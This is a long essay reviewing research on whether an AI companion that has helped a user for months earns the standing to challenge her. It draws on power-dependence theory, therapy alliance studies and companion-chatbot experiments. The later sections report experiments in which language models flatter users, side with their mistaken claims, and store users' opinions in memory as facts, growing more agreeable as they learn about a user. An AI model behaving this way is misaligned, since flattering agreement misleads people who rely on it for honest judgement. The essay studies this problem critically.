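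Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offers a way to work out who ends up on top. He argued that power is a property of a relationship, so that calling someone powerful means little until you say over whom. For two people A and B:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

A's power over B here is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere.

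Walter, a hypothetical 84-year-old, lives alone. His neighbour Joan has driven him to the hospital every week for two years, and there is no bus. Joan enjoys his company but has plenty of other company. Emerson leaves the exact formula to experiment, so this example defines dependence as the importance of what someone gets divided by how easily they could replace it, each scored from 1 to 10. Walter's lifts score 9 for importance and 1 for ease of replacement, so his dependence is 9. Joan's enjoyment of his company scores 3 and 6, so hers is 0.5. Joan's power advantage is the difference, 8.5, though she may never have noticed it. If a volunteer driving scheme opened and raised Walter's ease of replacement to 3, his dependence would fall to 3 and Joan's advantage to 2.5, even if their feelings about each other stayed the same.

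One evening Joan tells Walter that he is drinking too much, and he takes it well. Premise 1 predicts this, because she has earned a good deal of goodwill by giving him lifts for two years. Emerson's principle predicts it too, because Walter now depends on those lifts, which gives Joan power over him. His reply could be a response to either the goodwill or the power, and he may not know which himself.

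The power also remains if Walter owes her nothing, because he still needs to get to the hospital. The encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of* explains that Gouldner's norm makes exceptions for the very young, the sick and the old, so few people would expect Walter to repay the lifts.

Emerson describes another process, cost reduction, that would make the two even harder to tell apart. The weaker person in an unequal pair can make the stronger one's demands less painful by changing what he values. Walter might decide that he never really enjoyed whisky. To Joan this would look like persuasion, but Walter would be just as dependent on her as before and just as exposed to her next demand.

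Unequal need also makes it harder for the weaker side to object. If Joan drives too fast, Walter will hesitate to mention it. Homans describes an experiment by Harold Gerard that shows how a valued relationship discourages dissent. Gerard told some discussion groups that their members would like one another very much, and told others that they wouldn't. Among people who strongly disagreed with their group, 44% of those in the friendly groups later moved towards its opinion, compared with 9% in the others. Emerson similarly reports from his own work that people conformed more when they cared more about a group and less when other groups accepted them.

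There are ways out of an unequal relationship. Walter could skip his appointments or find another driver. He could also make himself matter more to Joan. Emerson observes that people often do this with praise and prestige, which are easy to give. Or Walter and the others on the street who rely on Joan could deal with her together. Finding another driver would also roughly settle the question about the whisky. If Walter still listens to Joan when three other people would happily drive him, his dependence on her for lifts can't be the reason.

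By the same test, if Ruth has come to need her nightly conversation and has nobody else to have it with, nearly all the dependence is hers. The software needs nothing from her, and the company that sells it would lose one subscriber out of many if she left.

### Friends who don't keep count

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills thought it was a mistake to treat friendship as an exchange of favors. They distinguished exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit because they have received one or expect one back, from communal relationships, in which they give it because the other person needs it. Colleagues and business contacts usually have exchange relationships, while friends and families usually have communal ones.

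In *Interpersonal Attraction in Exchange and Communal Relationships* (1979), Clark and Mills tested this on 96 unmarried male students. Each worked on a word task at the same time as an attractive woman and could send her spare letters. Some men had learned that she was new to the university and keen to meet people, and others that she was married. She thanked each man for the letters, and in half the cases she also gave him one of her points in return. Being repaid made the men who thought she was married like her more, but it made those who had reason to hope for friendship or romance like her less.

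A second experiment, with 80 women, tested how asking for a favour after doing one affects liking. The request made the other woman more likeable to participants who expected an exchange relationship with her, and less likeable to those who expected a communal one.

Clark later tested whether people keep track of what each partner contributes. In *Record Keeping in Two Types of Relationships* (1984), pairs took turns finding number sequences in a grid for a shared reward. The second person could use a pen of the same colour as the first person's or a different colour, which would show who had found what. Strangers chose a different colour more often than friends did.

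If Clark and Mills are right, a friend warns Ruth about the restaurant because Ruth is about to lose her savings and needs the warning, and giving it doesn't use up any goodwill. The friend's concern justifies the warning, and the years of friendship matter mainly as evidence that the concern is real. Somebody who had known Ruth for a month but obviously cared about her could say the same thing. On this view, a friend who brings up the divorce to get Ruth to listen is worse than tactless, because she has shown Ruth that she was keeping count.

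This is a good objection to the idea of a balance, but the evidence for it is narrower than it looks. The men in the first experiment had no relationship with the woman yet. Someone who promptly repays a small kindness may be signalling that she doesn't want one, which would be disappointing whether or not friends keep track of favours. Blau also anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that people often value a favour mainly as a sign of support, and that the efforts of equals tend to balance over the long run because a lasting imbalance makes one of them doubt whether the support is mutual. Karen Rook's 1987 study of elderly widows fits this, since women whose exchanges with others were unbalanced in either direction tended to be lonelier.

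So friends probably notice years of favours but not single ones. Clark and Mills's description seems to fit criticism better. When a friend criticises her, Ruth is unlikely to review the friend's recent favours before deciding whether to be offended, but she will care whether the friend is on her side. The men in the Antarctic seem to have judged their leaders in a similar way.

### Challenge as part of the job

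Psychotherapy mixes the two kinds of relationship. The client pays, which is an exchange, but only the therapist gives care, and that care depends on what the client needs. Clients come because they want something to change, so from the first session a therapist has some permission to challenge them, which a friend might take years to earn. Because researchers have measured these relationships for decades, therapy is a useful place to test whether a bond earns someone the standing to disagree.

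Edward Bordin (1979) defined the therapeutic alliance as agreement on the goals of treatment, agreement on how to pursue them, and an emotional bond between client and therapist. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger et al., 2018) combined 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between the alliance and the outcome of therapy. Squaring that correlation shows that differences in alliance are associated with about 8% of the variation in outcome. This is modest, but few other features of therapy predict the outcome as reliably.

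Part of the correlation between alliance and outcome may arise because patients who are getting better like their therapist more. In 2020, Flückiger and colleagues followed 5,350 patients from 17 studies through their early sessions and found effects in both directions. Patients had fewer symptoms after their alliance was better than usual for them, and fewer symptoms also preceded a better alliance.

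Therapists also study ruptures, moments when the alliance is strained, such as when a client feels misunderstood or goes silent after a hurtful remark. Eubanks, Muran and Safran (2018), in *Alliance Rupture Repair*, found a correlation of 0.29 between repairing ruptures and good outcomes, across 11 studies and 1,314 patients. This is encouraging for anyone who has to say unwelcome things, since a relationship can survive a bad reaction. But in six studies, patients whose therapists received training or supervision in repairing ruptures did only slightly better, and the difference could have been chance. The training may have been poor, or the patients who make up with their therapists may be the ones who would have recovered anyway.

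None of this shows what happens when a therapist challenges a client. The most cited study on that question is Miller, Benefield and Tonigan's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking* (1993). They offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up, in which a therapist assessed their drinking and then discussed the results with them. They randomly assigned clients to start immediately or after a wait, and to receive either a confrontational style, in which the therapist argued with clients who played down the problem, or an empathic one, in which the therapist listened and reflected back what they said.

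Clients cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks, and most of the improvement lasted a year. The two styles didn't differ significantly in their effect on drinking, but the confrontational style produced more resistance, such as arguing and interrupting, and clients who resisted more were drinking more a year later. In the recordings, the more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client tended to drink at one year (a correlation of 0.65).

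That last number has made the study famous, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Miller and colleagues randomised the therapists' style, which made no clear difference to drinking. They didn't randomise how often a therapist confronted a particular client, and a therapist may well confront a client more because he is denying everything and already drinking heavily. The finding about resistance is more secure because it compares the randomised groups. Patterson and Forgatch (1985) supported it with a different design, in which therapists working with parents alternated between periods of teaching and confronting and periods without either. The parents' resistance rose and fell accordingly.

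Clients in both of Miller's groups heard their assessment results, which must have been unpleasant for most of them. The experiment compared two ways of delivering bad news, so it doesn't support withholding it. It also lasted only two sessions, so even the confrontational therapist was nearly a stranger. We can't tell from it whether the same clients would have accepted the same arguments after knowing the therapist for eight months.

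### Bond first, or skill first?

Moyers, Miller and Hendrickson (2005) came closer to that question in *How Does Motivational Interviewing Work?* Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that avoids confrontation, and they expected that confronting or warning clients would make them withdraw. But when therapists with strong interpersonal skills did so, their clients tended to become more involved in the session. A good relationship may have made the confrontation acceptable. Or these therapists may have been good at choosing what to say and when, and hearing something true from someone perceptive may have improved the relationship.

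There is some evidence for skill. In a study of 331 clients of 80 therapists, Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007) found that therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances got better results than other therapists. But among the clients of any one therapist, those with a stronger alliance did no better than the rest. If the bond itself caused the improvement, a therapist's closest clients should have improved more. The study measured recovery, though, not how clients responded to being challenged.

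Recording more sessions would only partly help. Researchers could compare each client's sessions with one another to check whether the client accepts a challenge more readily after a week when the alliance was unusually strong. But therapists choose when to challenge, and a good one will raise a client's drinking on a day when the client seems ready to talk about it, so that readiness could explain the acceptance instead of the alliance.

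A better design would randomly assign clients to hear the same kind of challenge in either the second session or the twelfth. If clients took it better in the twelfth, the bond might be the reason, but by then the therapist would also know far more about them. A third group would therefore hear the challenge in the twelfth session from a new therapist who had read the complete file. Comparing the two twelfth-session groups would show what the relationship adds beyond the therapist's knowledge of the client.

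To test whether good challenges build the bond, researchers would also have to randomise skill. They would assign clients to receive an early challenge from a therapist trained to deliver it well, a clumsy early challenge, or no challenge, and ask all of them to rate the alliance several weeks later. If skilled challenges build the bond, the first group should feel closer to their therapists than the clients who weren't challenged. If the bond makes challenges acceptable, even a clumsy one should do little harm once the relationship is well established.

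Such trials would be awkward to run with people, because a client can tell that someone who has only read the file is a stranger. Researchers could give an AI companion the file without the shared history by changing what it reads before it answers, much as Akbulut and colleagues did with their intake survey.

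## Whether users extend the same credit to an AI

Premise 2 of the argument is that a long-term AI companion accumulates the same kind of goodwill as a helpful person. For that to matter, users would have to think better of a companion the longer they used it, and tolerate more disagreement from it as a result. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on how people grow attached to companions, but very little on whether attachment makes disagreement easier to accept.

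### How attachment grows

About twenty years ago, researchers at MIT built an animated exercise adviser called Laura, which spoke in a synthetic voice while users picked their replies from a menu. They randomly assigned 101 people to three versions of a month-long exercise programme. One group talked for about ten minutes a day to a friendly Laura that made small talk, joked, sympathised and referred to earlier conversations. A second group got the same advice from a businesslike Laura, and a control group had no adviser.

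By the end, people with the friendly Laura liked her more than people with the businesslike version did (5.2 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). When they said goodbye on the last day, 69% of them chose the line about missing Laura, compared with 35% of the businesslike group. But they didn't exercise any more than the others. Of the three parts of Bordin's alliance, only the emotional bond was stronger, and they didn't agree with Laura more about goals or methods. The bond hardly changed after the first week, scoring 4.51 on day 7 and 4.64 on day 27.

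This counts against premise 2. Both versions of Laura gave the same help, so people liked the friendlier one more because of its manner. That extra liking didn't make them more willing to follow advice, even though they had signed up to hear it, and it grew little over three more weeks of daily contact. But Laura's conversations were scripted, and the script introduced all the friendly touches within the first seven sessions, so the relationship had little room to develop afterwards. A language model can respond to whatever someone tells it, and attachment to one might keep growing for longer.

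Hwang and colleagues gave 110 of the companion users they had surveyed a plain new chatbot to talk to once a week for four weeks. From the second session on, the chatbot had transcripts of their earlier sessions. Each week participants rated it on 22 measures, such as how intelligent it seemed and how attached they felt to it. The researchers compared these ratings with those the participants had given their own Replika or Character.ai companions.

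In the first week, the new chatbot did surprisingly well, and people thought it about as intelligent as their own companion. In the second week, it fell further behind on 16 of the 22 measures. Hwang and colleagues write that the ratings converged from the third week on, meaning that the gap began to close then. Most ratings still differed significantly that week. By the fourth week, 13 of the 22 no longer differed significantly, but only 84 people were still taking part, and those who liked the chatbot least may have been the most likely to leave. On questions about whether the companion was irreplaceable, the new chatbot was still 0.8 points behind on a seven-point scale.

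Hollander set aside how length of membership alone affects credit, and these ratings suggest that goodwill might not simply rise with it. The good ratings in the first week probably reflect people's earlier experience, since those who rated their own companion more highly also rated the new one more highly. Hollander's model allows for this, because people can get credit in one group for their position elsewhere, but here a chatbot got it from someone's experience with a different company's product. If Ruth switched to a new companion, it might start with some of the goodwill that the old one had built up.

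Interviews show more clearly what the goodwill consists of. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries from 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support and then interviewed them. Nine had drifted into this use from more practical ones. Eleven described a later stage in which they used the AI out of habit and felt close to it. After six months, one of them would pick up the phone and start talking without thinking much about the subject.

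But 17 of the 24 also said they came to trust the AI partly by learning to shape its replies. One wrote in her diary that she liked it "because I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". People don't usually come to trust a friend this way. If Ruth trusts her companion partly because she can control it, she might see an objection she didn't ask for as a fault in how she trained it, and correct the companion instead of reconsidering the restaurant.

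Half of the participants worried that the AI told people what they wanted to hear. Some thought it was up to them to ask for a different opinion when they wanted one. That is sensible, but it doesn't help when people don't think to ask.

The 15 companion users whom Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed also described growing closer to their companions over time. Several attributed this to memory. They felt heard when a companion could refer to past conversations, and they told it more. Some deleted conversations to change what their companion had stored about them. Ruth can't erase an old friend's memory of something embarrassing she said.

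### How people react when an AI disagrees

None of these studies measured how people reacted to being contradicted. A proper test of premise 2 would vary both how long people had used a companion and whether it challenged them, but no such study has turned up. The experiments on disagreement and refusal used short encounters of at most a session or two. They can't show what eight months of use would add, but they give some idea of what makes people accept a challenge from software.

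In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants picked an option, saw advice from an AI and could then change their answer. One group got advice every time. The other group got none on two of the middle four questions. That group had read that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, but the researchers chose the two questions at random. The advice was always sound, but participants never learned whether their answers were right.

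The researchers then looked at the last two questions, on which everyone received advice. The 115 people who rated their own financial skill most highly followed it 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice earlier, and 38.2% of the time if it had always given it. The others followed it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes withheld advice (68.1%) than if it had always given it (73.4%), but that difference was small enough to be chance.

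Confident users seem to have stayed more willing to accept suggestions when the adviser was sometimes silent. On questions they had first got wrong, their acceptance of suggestions fell from 56.7% early in the session to 41.4% later with the constant adviser, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% with the selective one. Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who trust their own judgement get tired of weighing it against someone else's. That is plausible, but they estimate that the reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, so most of the 15-point difference probably has another cause.

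The constant adviser was also designed to disagree with people more often. Among confident participants, the number of disagreements they had heard did not predict whether they accepted later advice, and the decline was if anything steeper among those who had heard fewer. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement uses up credit, since in that case the participants who had heard the most disagreement should have become the least receptive.

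This result is limited evidence. Only some of the 115 confident participants had the constant adviser, so the test could have missed a real effect, and the whole session lasted about fifteen minutes. The result may not count against Hollander either, because people expect a financial adviser to have opinions about their choices, so an adviser that offers them isn't deviating. Ruth expected help with the wording of a message, so for her a challenge would be a deviation.

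Still, the result suggests that even a companion without any credit could be heard better if it commented selectively. If Ruth thinks she is good with money, she may listen more carefully to a companion that comments on a few of her plans than to one that comments on all of them. That would apply on the first day as much as in month eight.

Refusals are a stronger kind of challenge. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring requests they would normally make of an AI, such as turning notes into an outline, and showed them refusals in styles that included apologetic, humorous, romantic and openly insulting. The researchers measured acceptance by how willing a writer was to think about whether to use AI for the task, rather than just look for a way around the refusal.

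Qin and colleagues found that acceptance partly depended on a "relational" dimension, which concerns the role each writer wanted the AI to play rather than the length of the relationship. Those who wanted a tool preferred a short, factual refusal and disliked scolding. Those who wanted a collaborator would accept a lecture on the value of doing their own writing, which one of them found caring, but thought remarks about their laziness were too personal. A few liked an AI that provoked them and took its insults as a dare. Some said that if the AI's manner was wrong, they wouldn't be in the mood to consider its reasons.

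The same refusal was therefore welcome or offensive depending on the role the writer had given the AI, before the AI had done anything to earn goodwill. This fits Hollander's distinction between common expectations and the expectations of a particular role better than it fits a growing balance of credit. It also suggests that time could matter by changing the AI's role. Ruth's companion may have started as a tool for writing to her landlord and become the thing she talks to on bad evenings, and the new role may allow less criticism than the old one. Pointing out a flaw in her letter was part of the tool's job, but she may not want to hear about the flaw when she turns to the companion for comfort.

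The experiments on flattery examine what a companion gains by agreeing. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either changed its position to match theirs or kept giving a balanced view. People were less defensive when the chatbot came to agree with them. But agreeing made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, perhaps because praise and agreement together looked like a sales technique. Agreeing had the opposite effects on authenticity and trust when the chatbot was neutral.

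An AI that agrees with users' false beliefs can also lose their trust. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which one group used a model that did this. That group relied on the model only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, whereas trust rose in the group whose model didn't go along with false beliefs.

Eight months of agreement could therefore have raised Ruth's trust in her companion or lowered it, depending on whether she noticed. The neutral chatbot is the more worrying case because it gained trust by repeating people's opinions back to them, which gave them no reason to think its judgement was good. By month eight, a companion could have gained plenty of this kind of trust while doing very little to deserve it. Sun and Wang's experiment doesn't show whether that trust would survive the companion's first serious objection, because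 the chatbot never went back to disagreeing.

Roboticists have an idea that resembles Hollander's credit more closely. Holthaus (2021), in *How does a robot's social credibility relate to its perceived trustworthiness?*, uses "social credibility" to mean how well a robot follows the social norms around it, and suggests that a robot that breaks them may have less authority as a safety monitor. But this is a short position paper without new data, and it doesn't claim that good behaviour adds up over months.

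Premise 2 is only half supported. People become attached to companions, sometimes within weeks, but nobody has shown that attachment makes them more tolerant of disagreement.

The missing study would be feasible. As with therapists, researchers could have a companion raise the same objection early with some users and late with others. They could randomly assign the late group to receive either practical help or only pleasant conversation before the objection. If credit works as it does in groups, the users who received help should take the objection best. Researchers could also replace the underlying model partway through but keep the companion's notes, to test whether users' goodwill depends on the shared history or on how a particular model talks.

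### When the company changes the model

OpenAI ran a rough version of that last test in August 2025, though not as an experiment. It made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, while the service itself continued. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user complained that GPT-5 ignored people's emotions and was "even daring to make demands". Another wrote that a lot of smart people are assholes, so they didn't care whether the new model was smarter.

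These users didn't give GPT-5 credit for what GPT-4o had done for them. The complaint about demands is what Hollander would expect people to say about a pushy newcomer, and it suggests that users can feel goodwill toward a particular model's manner as well as toward the service. But it doesn't show that the same user would have accepted demands from GPT-4o. OpenAI had described an earlier version of GPT-4o as overly flattering, so its admirers may have had little experience of it contradicting them. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to write under the hashtag.

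*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in romantic or close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, using more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. Participants found model updates and new safety restrictions more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Many tried to get the old companion back, for instance by writing instructions for how it should behave or moving it to another company's service.

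This is a problem for any plan to have a companion challenge its user more over time. Hollander thought a group would forgive a leader's unusual behaviour only if it believed the leader sincerely wanted to belong. If an old friend suddenly becomes blunt, Ruth can ask herself what has worried the friend, but if her companion does, she has to consider that the company may have updated it. A companion designed to grow readier to challenge her would look much the same to her as one whose model had changed, and she might respond in the same way, by instructing it to stop.

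### Can a companion seem sincere?

People judge someone's sincerity partly by what that person gives up. The friend who sat with Ruth through her divorce gave up evenings, and sometimes kept her own opinion to herself when she agreed with Ruth. A companion gives up nothing by agreeing, and it can be just as patient with every other user at the same moment. Its eight months of support are therefore weak evidence that it is on Ruth's side, although they may be good evidence that it is useful. Hollander's alpha value requires only usefulness, so a companion could earn credit for competence without seeming committed to anyone.

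Disagreement may be better evidence. One of Volpato and colleagues' participants reasoned that a company would lose customers if its AI always opposed them. Anyone who believes this has some reason to take an objection seriously, since letting the matter go would have been easier for the company. Sun and Wang's results fit this, because the complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it kept to its balanced view. The effect would depend on the subject. A warning about the restaurant doesn't obviously benefit the company, but Ruth should be suspicious if the companion warns her against cancelling her subscription.

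Users seem able to make this kind of distinction. Chiu and Foote found that people often trusted their companion while doubting the company behind it. This is slightly odd, since the company decides how the companion behaves, but it means someone can feel goodwill towards a companion and still wonder whether an objection came from the company.

Hollander's condition also requires a group that someone could want to belong to. Ruth and her companion have no other members to impress, and the companion can't show commitment by staying because it has no way to leave. Ruth also decides much of what counts as good behaviour. If she has told it to be supportive or blunt, its agreement or criticism shows only that it follows instructions.

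A user who doubts a companion's sincerity can ask about it, as they would with a friend, but the answer may be worthless. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) examined this problem in *Where the Evidence Lives* with Lita, a companion they built and ran for nine colleagues in Japan for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing through its conversations. When a new observation about a user's habits or about Lita itself matched an old one, the software was supposed to merge them and increase the confidence assigned to the result.

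Two of Lita's three kinds of memory never built anything up, because the software compared entries by splitting them into words at the spaces, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. The store of users' habits discarded 73.6% of its observations, and confidence never increased for any of them. Meanwhile, Lita described itself as changing and growing.

Only one of the nine colleagues agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations with them, and six said it was like someone they didn't really know yet. But they rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, even though the store meant to supply that understanding had mostly failed. They rated its memory of past conversations higher, at about two thirds of the scale, and that part did work. Ikeda and Ishikawa's explanation is that people can check a companion's claims against its behaviour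 or their own feelings, but can't see whether the underlying systems are running, so when it visibly succeeds at some things, they also credit it with things that never happened.

The ratings are weak evidence because they came from only nine users, all colleagues of the researchers. Someone as attached as Ruth might also believe more of what her companion told her about their relationship. The software fault is more instructive because people who had built the system and could read its code didn't notice it for months.

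Suppose Ruth's companion objects to the restaurant by telling her that it has known her for eight months and this isn't like her. It is asking for the credit she would give a friend, but she can't check whether anything in the system supports the claim. If it instead reminds her that she once mentioned her friend's café closing with its suppliers unpaid, she can check that against her own memory. Ikeda and Ishikawa similarly recommend that designers let users infer a relationship from what a companion does instead of having it announce one.

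## Why models tend to agree more as they learn about a user

Ruth might accept criticism from her companion after eight months, but by then the companion may be less likely to offer it. In Hollander's model, people who have gained credit are freer to disagree. But when researchers add information about a user to a language model's input, most of the models they have tested become more likely to side with that user. The effect ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending on the model and the form of the memory.

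### Ten stories in which the user was wrong

Jain and colleagues tested this using two weeks of chat records from their 38 students, who had each made about 90 queries. They took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster behaved badly in all ten. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any of the students could plausibly have told them, and gave them to five models. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters on 81.5% of a sample.

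Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's whole chat history, and with a short profile that a model wrote from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with chat history (percentage points) | Change with a profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
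| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in about 75% of cases when it had a user profile, compared with 30% without one. The pattern matters more than the exact scores because the models tested date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them.

In three of the models, a profile had more effect than the full history, even though it contains less information. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the history didn't. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the facts about the student. Ruth would get the same flattering answer whether the instruction or the facts caused it, but her companion's designers could change an instruction much more easily than they could do without memory.

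The researchers also filled the input with unrelated conversations of the same length, which contained nothing about the student. Sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Llama figures need particular caution because that model produced nonsense with 55% of the unrelated texts and 38% of the real histories, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

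Two weeks is also much shorter than eight months, and the experiment compared answers with and without a history rather than early and late in a relationship. Jain and colleagues expect longer histories to have stronger effects, but they didn't test that. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found a similar difference within single conversations about medicine, where 6.99% of answers were sycophantic when the conversation took several turns, compared with 2.53% when the user asked everything at once. One of its five models, GPT-OSS-120B, stayed below 1% in both cases.

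### Learning someone's politics

The ten stories measured agreement sycophancy. Jain and colleagues measured perspective sycophancy, where a model takes on the user's viewpoint, by asking two of the models to explain a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes. Each student read one answer from a model that had read their history and one from a model that hadn't, and rated on a four-point scale how close each answer was to their own views.

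A history alone made no significant difference, but it did have an effect when it let the model guess the student's politics. Students rated the accuracy of the model's description of their views, and each additional point of accuracy brought the explanations 0.20 points closer to the student's position with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points closer with GPT 4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess scored two points higher than no guess, so it brought the explanations about 0.4 and 0.24 points closer, respectively.

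Models that had described a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more or less likely to find fault with the student.

Perspective sycophancy is therefore the more likely of the two to grow as a companion gets to know its user. Over eight months, Ruth's companion has many chances to learn how she sees money, risk and loyalty.

### The right profile and the wrong one

A chat history gives a model information about the user, but it also places the model in an ongoing, friendly conversation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these two influences. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each tied to a persona and containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. They counted agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction, so models weren't penalised for agreeing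 with someone who was right.

Fourteen models answered each message under thirteen conditions. The researchers preceded the message with a one-paragraph profile of the right persona, a profile of someone else, or no profile. They combined these options with 32,000 tokens of conversation drawn from the same persona, a different one, or unrelated questions about mathematics, science and coding.

Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, while someone else's profile made little difference, so knowing who the user was mattered. But personal conversation without any profile also raised agreement, by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when it came from a different person. The technical questions lowered agreement by 1.45 points.

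That last result conflicts with Jain and colleagues' finding about unrelated text. Their filler included writing tasks and general information, which may be closer to ordinary chat than science problems are, and they tested mostly different models. Length alone probably isn't the general cause of increased agreement, since 32,000 tokens of science made the models slightly more willing to disagree.

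All 14 models agreed more when given a matching profile, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile had less effect when the technical questions separated it from the message, adding 3.87 points rather than 6.97. A companion that loads Ruth's profile at the start of each session might therefore be most likely to agree if she brings up the restaurant straight away.

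A user's attitude to disagreement mattered more than the profile did. With no personal context, the models wrongly agreed 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time with the most open ones. Ruth has asked only for help wording a message, so if she also seems to have made up her mind, she is the kind of user models most often fail to correct. The matching profile raised agreement about as much for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94 points).

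### How an opinion becomes a fact

Suppose Ruth says in month five that her friend is good with money, and the companion replies that the friend's café closed owing money to suppliers. If the memory system saves only what Ruth said, the companion in month eight will have a note that her friend is good with money but no record of its own objection.

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial memory systems do much the same. Its benchmark, MIST, starts with a short artificial conversation in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. The model later answers a neutral question on the same subject. In one condition it reads the whole conversation, and in the others it reads only what one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without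 any context switched to the user's mistaken answer.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time after reading the conversation, compared with 18.1% with notes from Zep, 34.3% with notes from MemOS and 41.2% with notes from Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the conversation and 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's average rate never exceeded 3.7%. That is less reassuring when Ruth asks a moral question, such as whether she has to tell her husband, than when she asks a factual one, such as how shareholders are repaid.

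To find the cause, Bensal and colleagues varied the text the model read and the prompt that presented it. On the moral questions, sycophancy was 12.6% when the model read the raw conversation with a minimal prompt, and 21.4% when the prompt presented the same conversation as memories. With extracted notes, it was 27.7% with the minimal prompt and 31.2% when the prompt presented the notes as memories. Most of the increase came from the notes, though calling the text a memory also seems to have given it extra weight.

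Pushback from the assistant in the original conversation hardly helped if the memory system didn't save it. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. Zep seems to keep more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. So if Ruth admits in month five that the café worries her, the system will probably record it, but if the companion raises the café and she brushes it off, the system may not record the objection.

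Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied assistants that write their own notes. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user made a doubtful claim in one chat, and the assistant then received three neutral questions in a new chat that the claim might seem relevant to. In one example, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never the answer to clutter. When asked in the next chat to write a decluttering guide for clients, the assistant told them to catalogue everything they owned.

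Across 16 models and two assistant frameworks, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a settled fact, and in 25.0% it didn't note that the claim came from the user. Some of the influence carried over to questions in a different field, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

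The assistants chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they would have relied on anyway. Comparing runs of the same task reduces this problem, and the difference was still 28.4 points.

Even an accurate note about a user can mislead a model. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) used only memories that were true and relevant to the question, and accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. (The test was probably small, since accuracy on each of its three benchmarks was a multiple of 4%, which would fit 25 questions each.) In their example, the user is a cardiologist, which is a good reason to explain a treatment in technical terms but not to recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's results support another. Likewise, Ruth may be desperate to leave her job, and a companion should probably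 bear that in mind when it words an objection, but her desperation doesn't make the restaurant a better investment.

### Where the agreement comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that companies train models on people's approval, and people approve of being told they are right. After withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on sycophancy* that signals such as a thumbs-up from users can favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

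Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation on three large datasets of people's choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. But ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was justified. For false moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one dataset and 2.3 points against it in another. These results are weak evidence that people in general teach models to flatter them, and the researchers didn't train any models on the data to test this.

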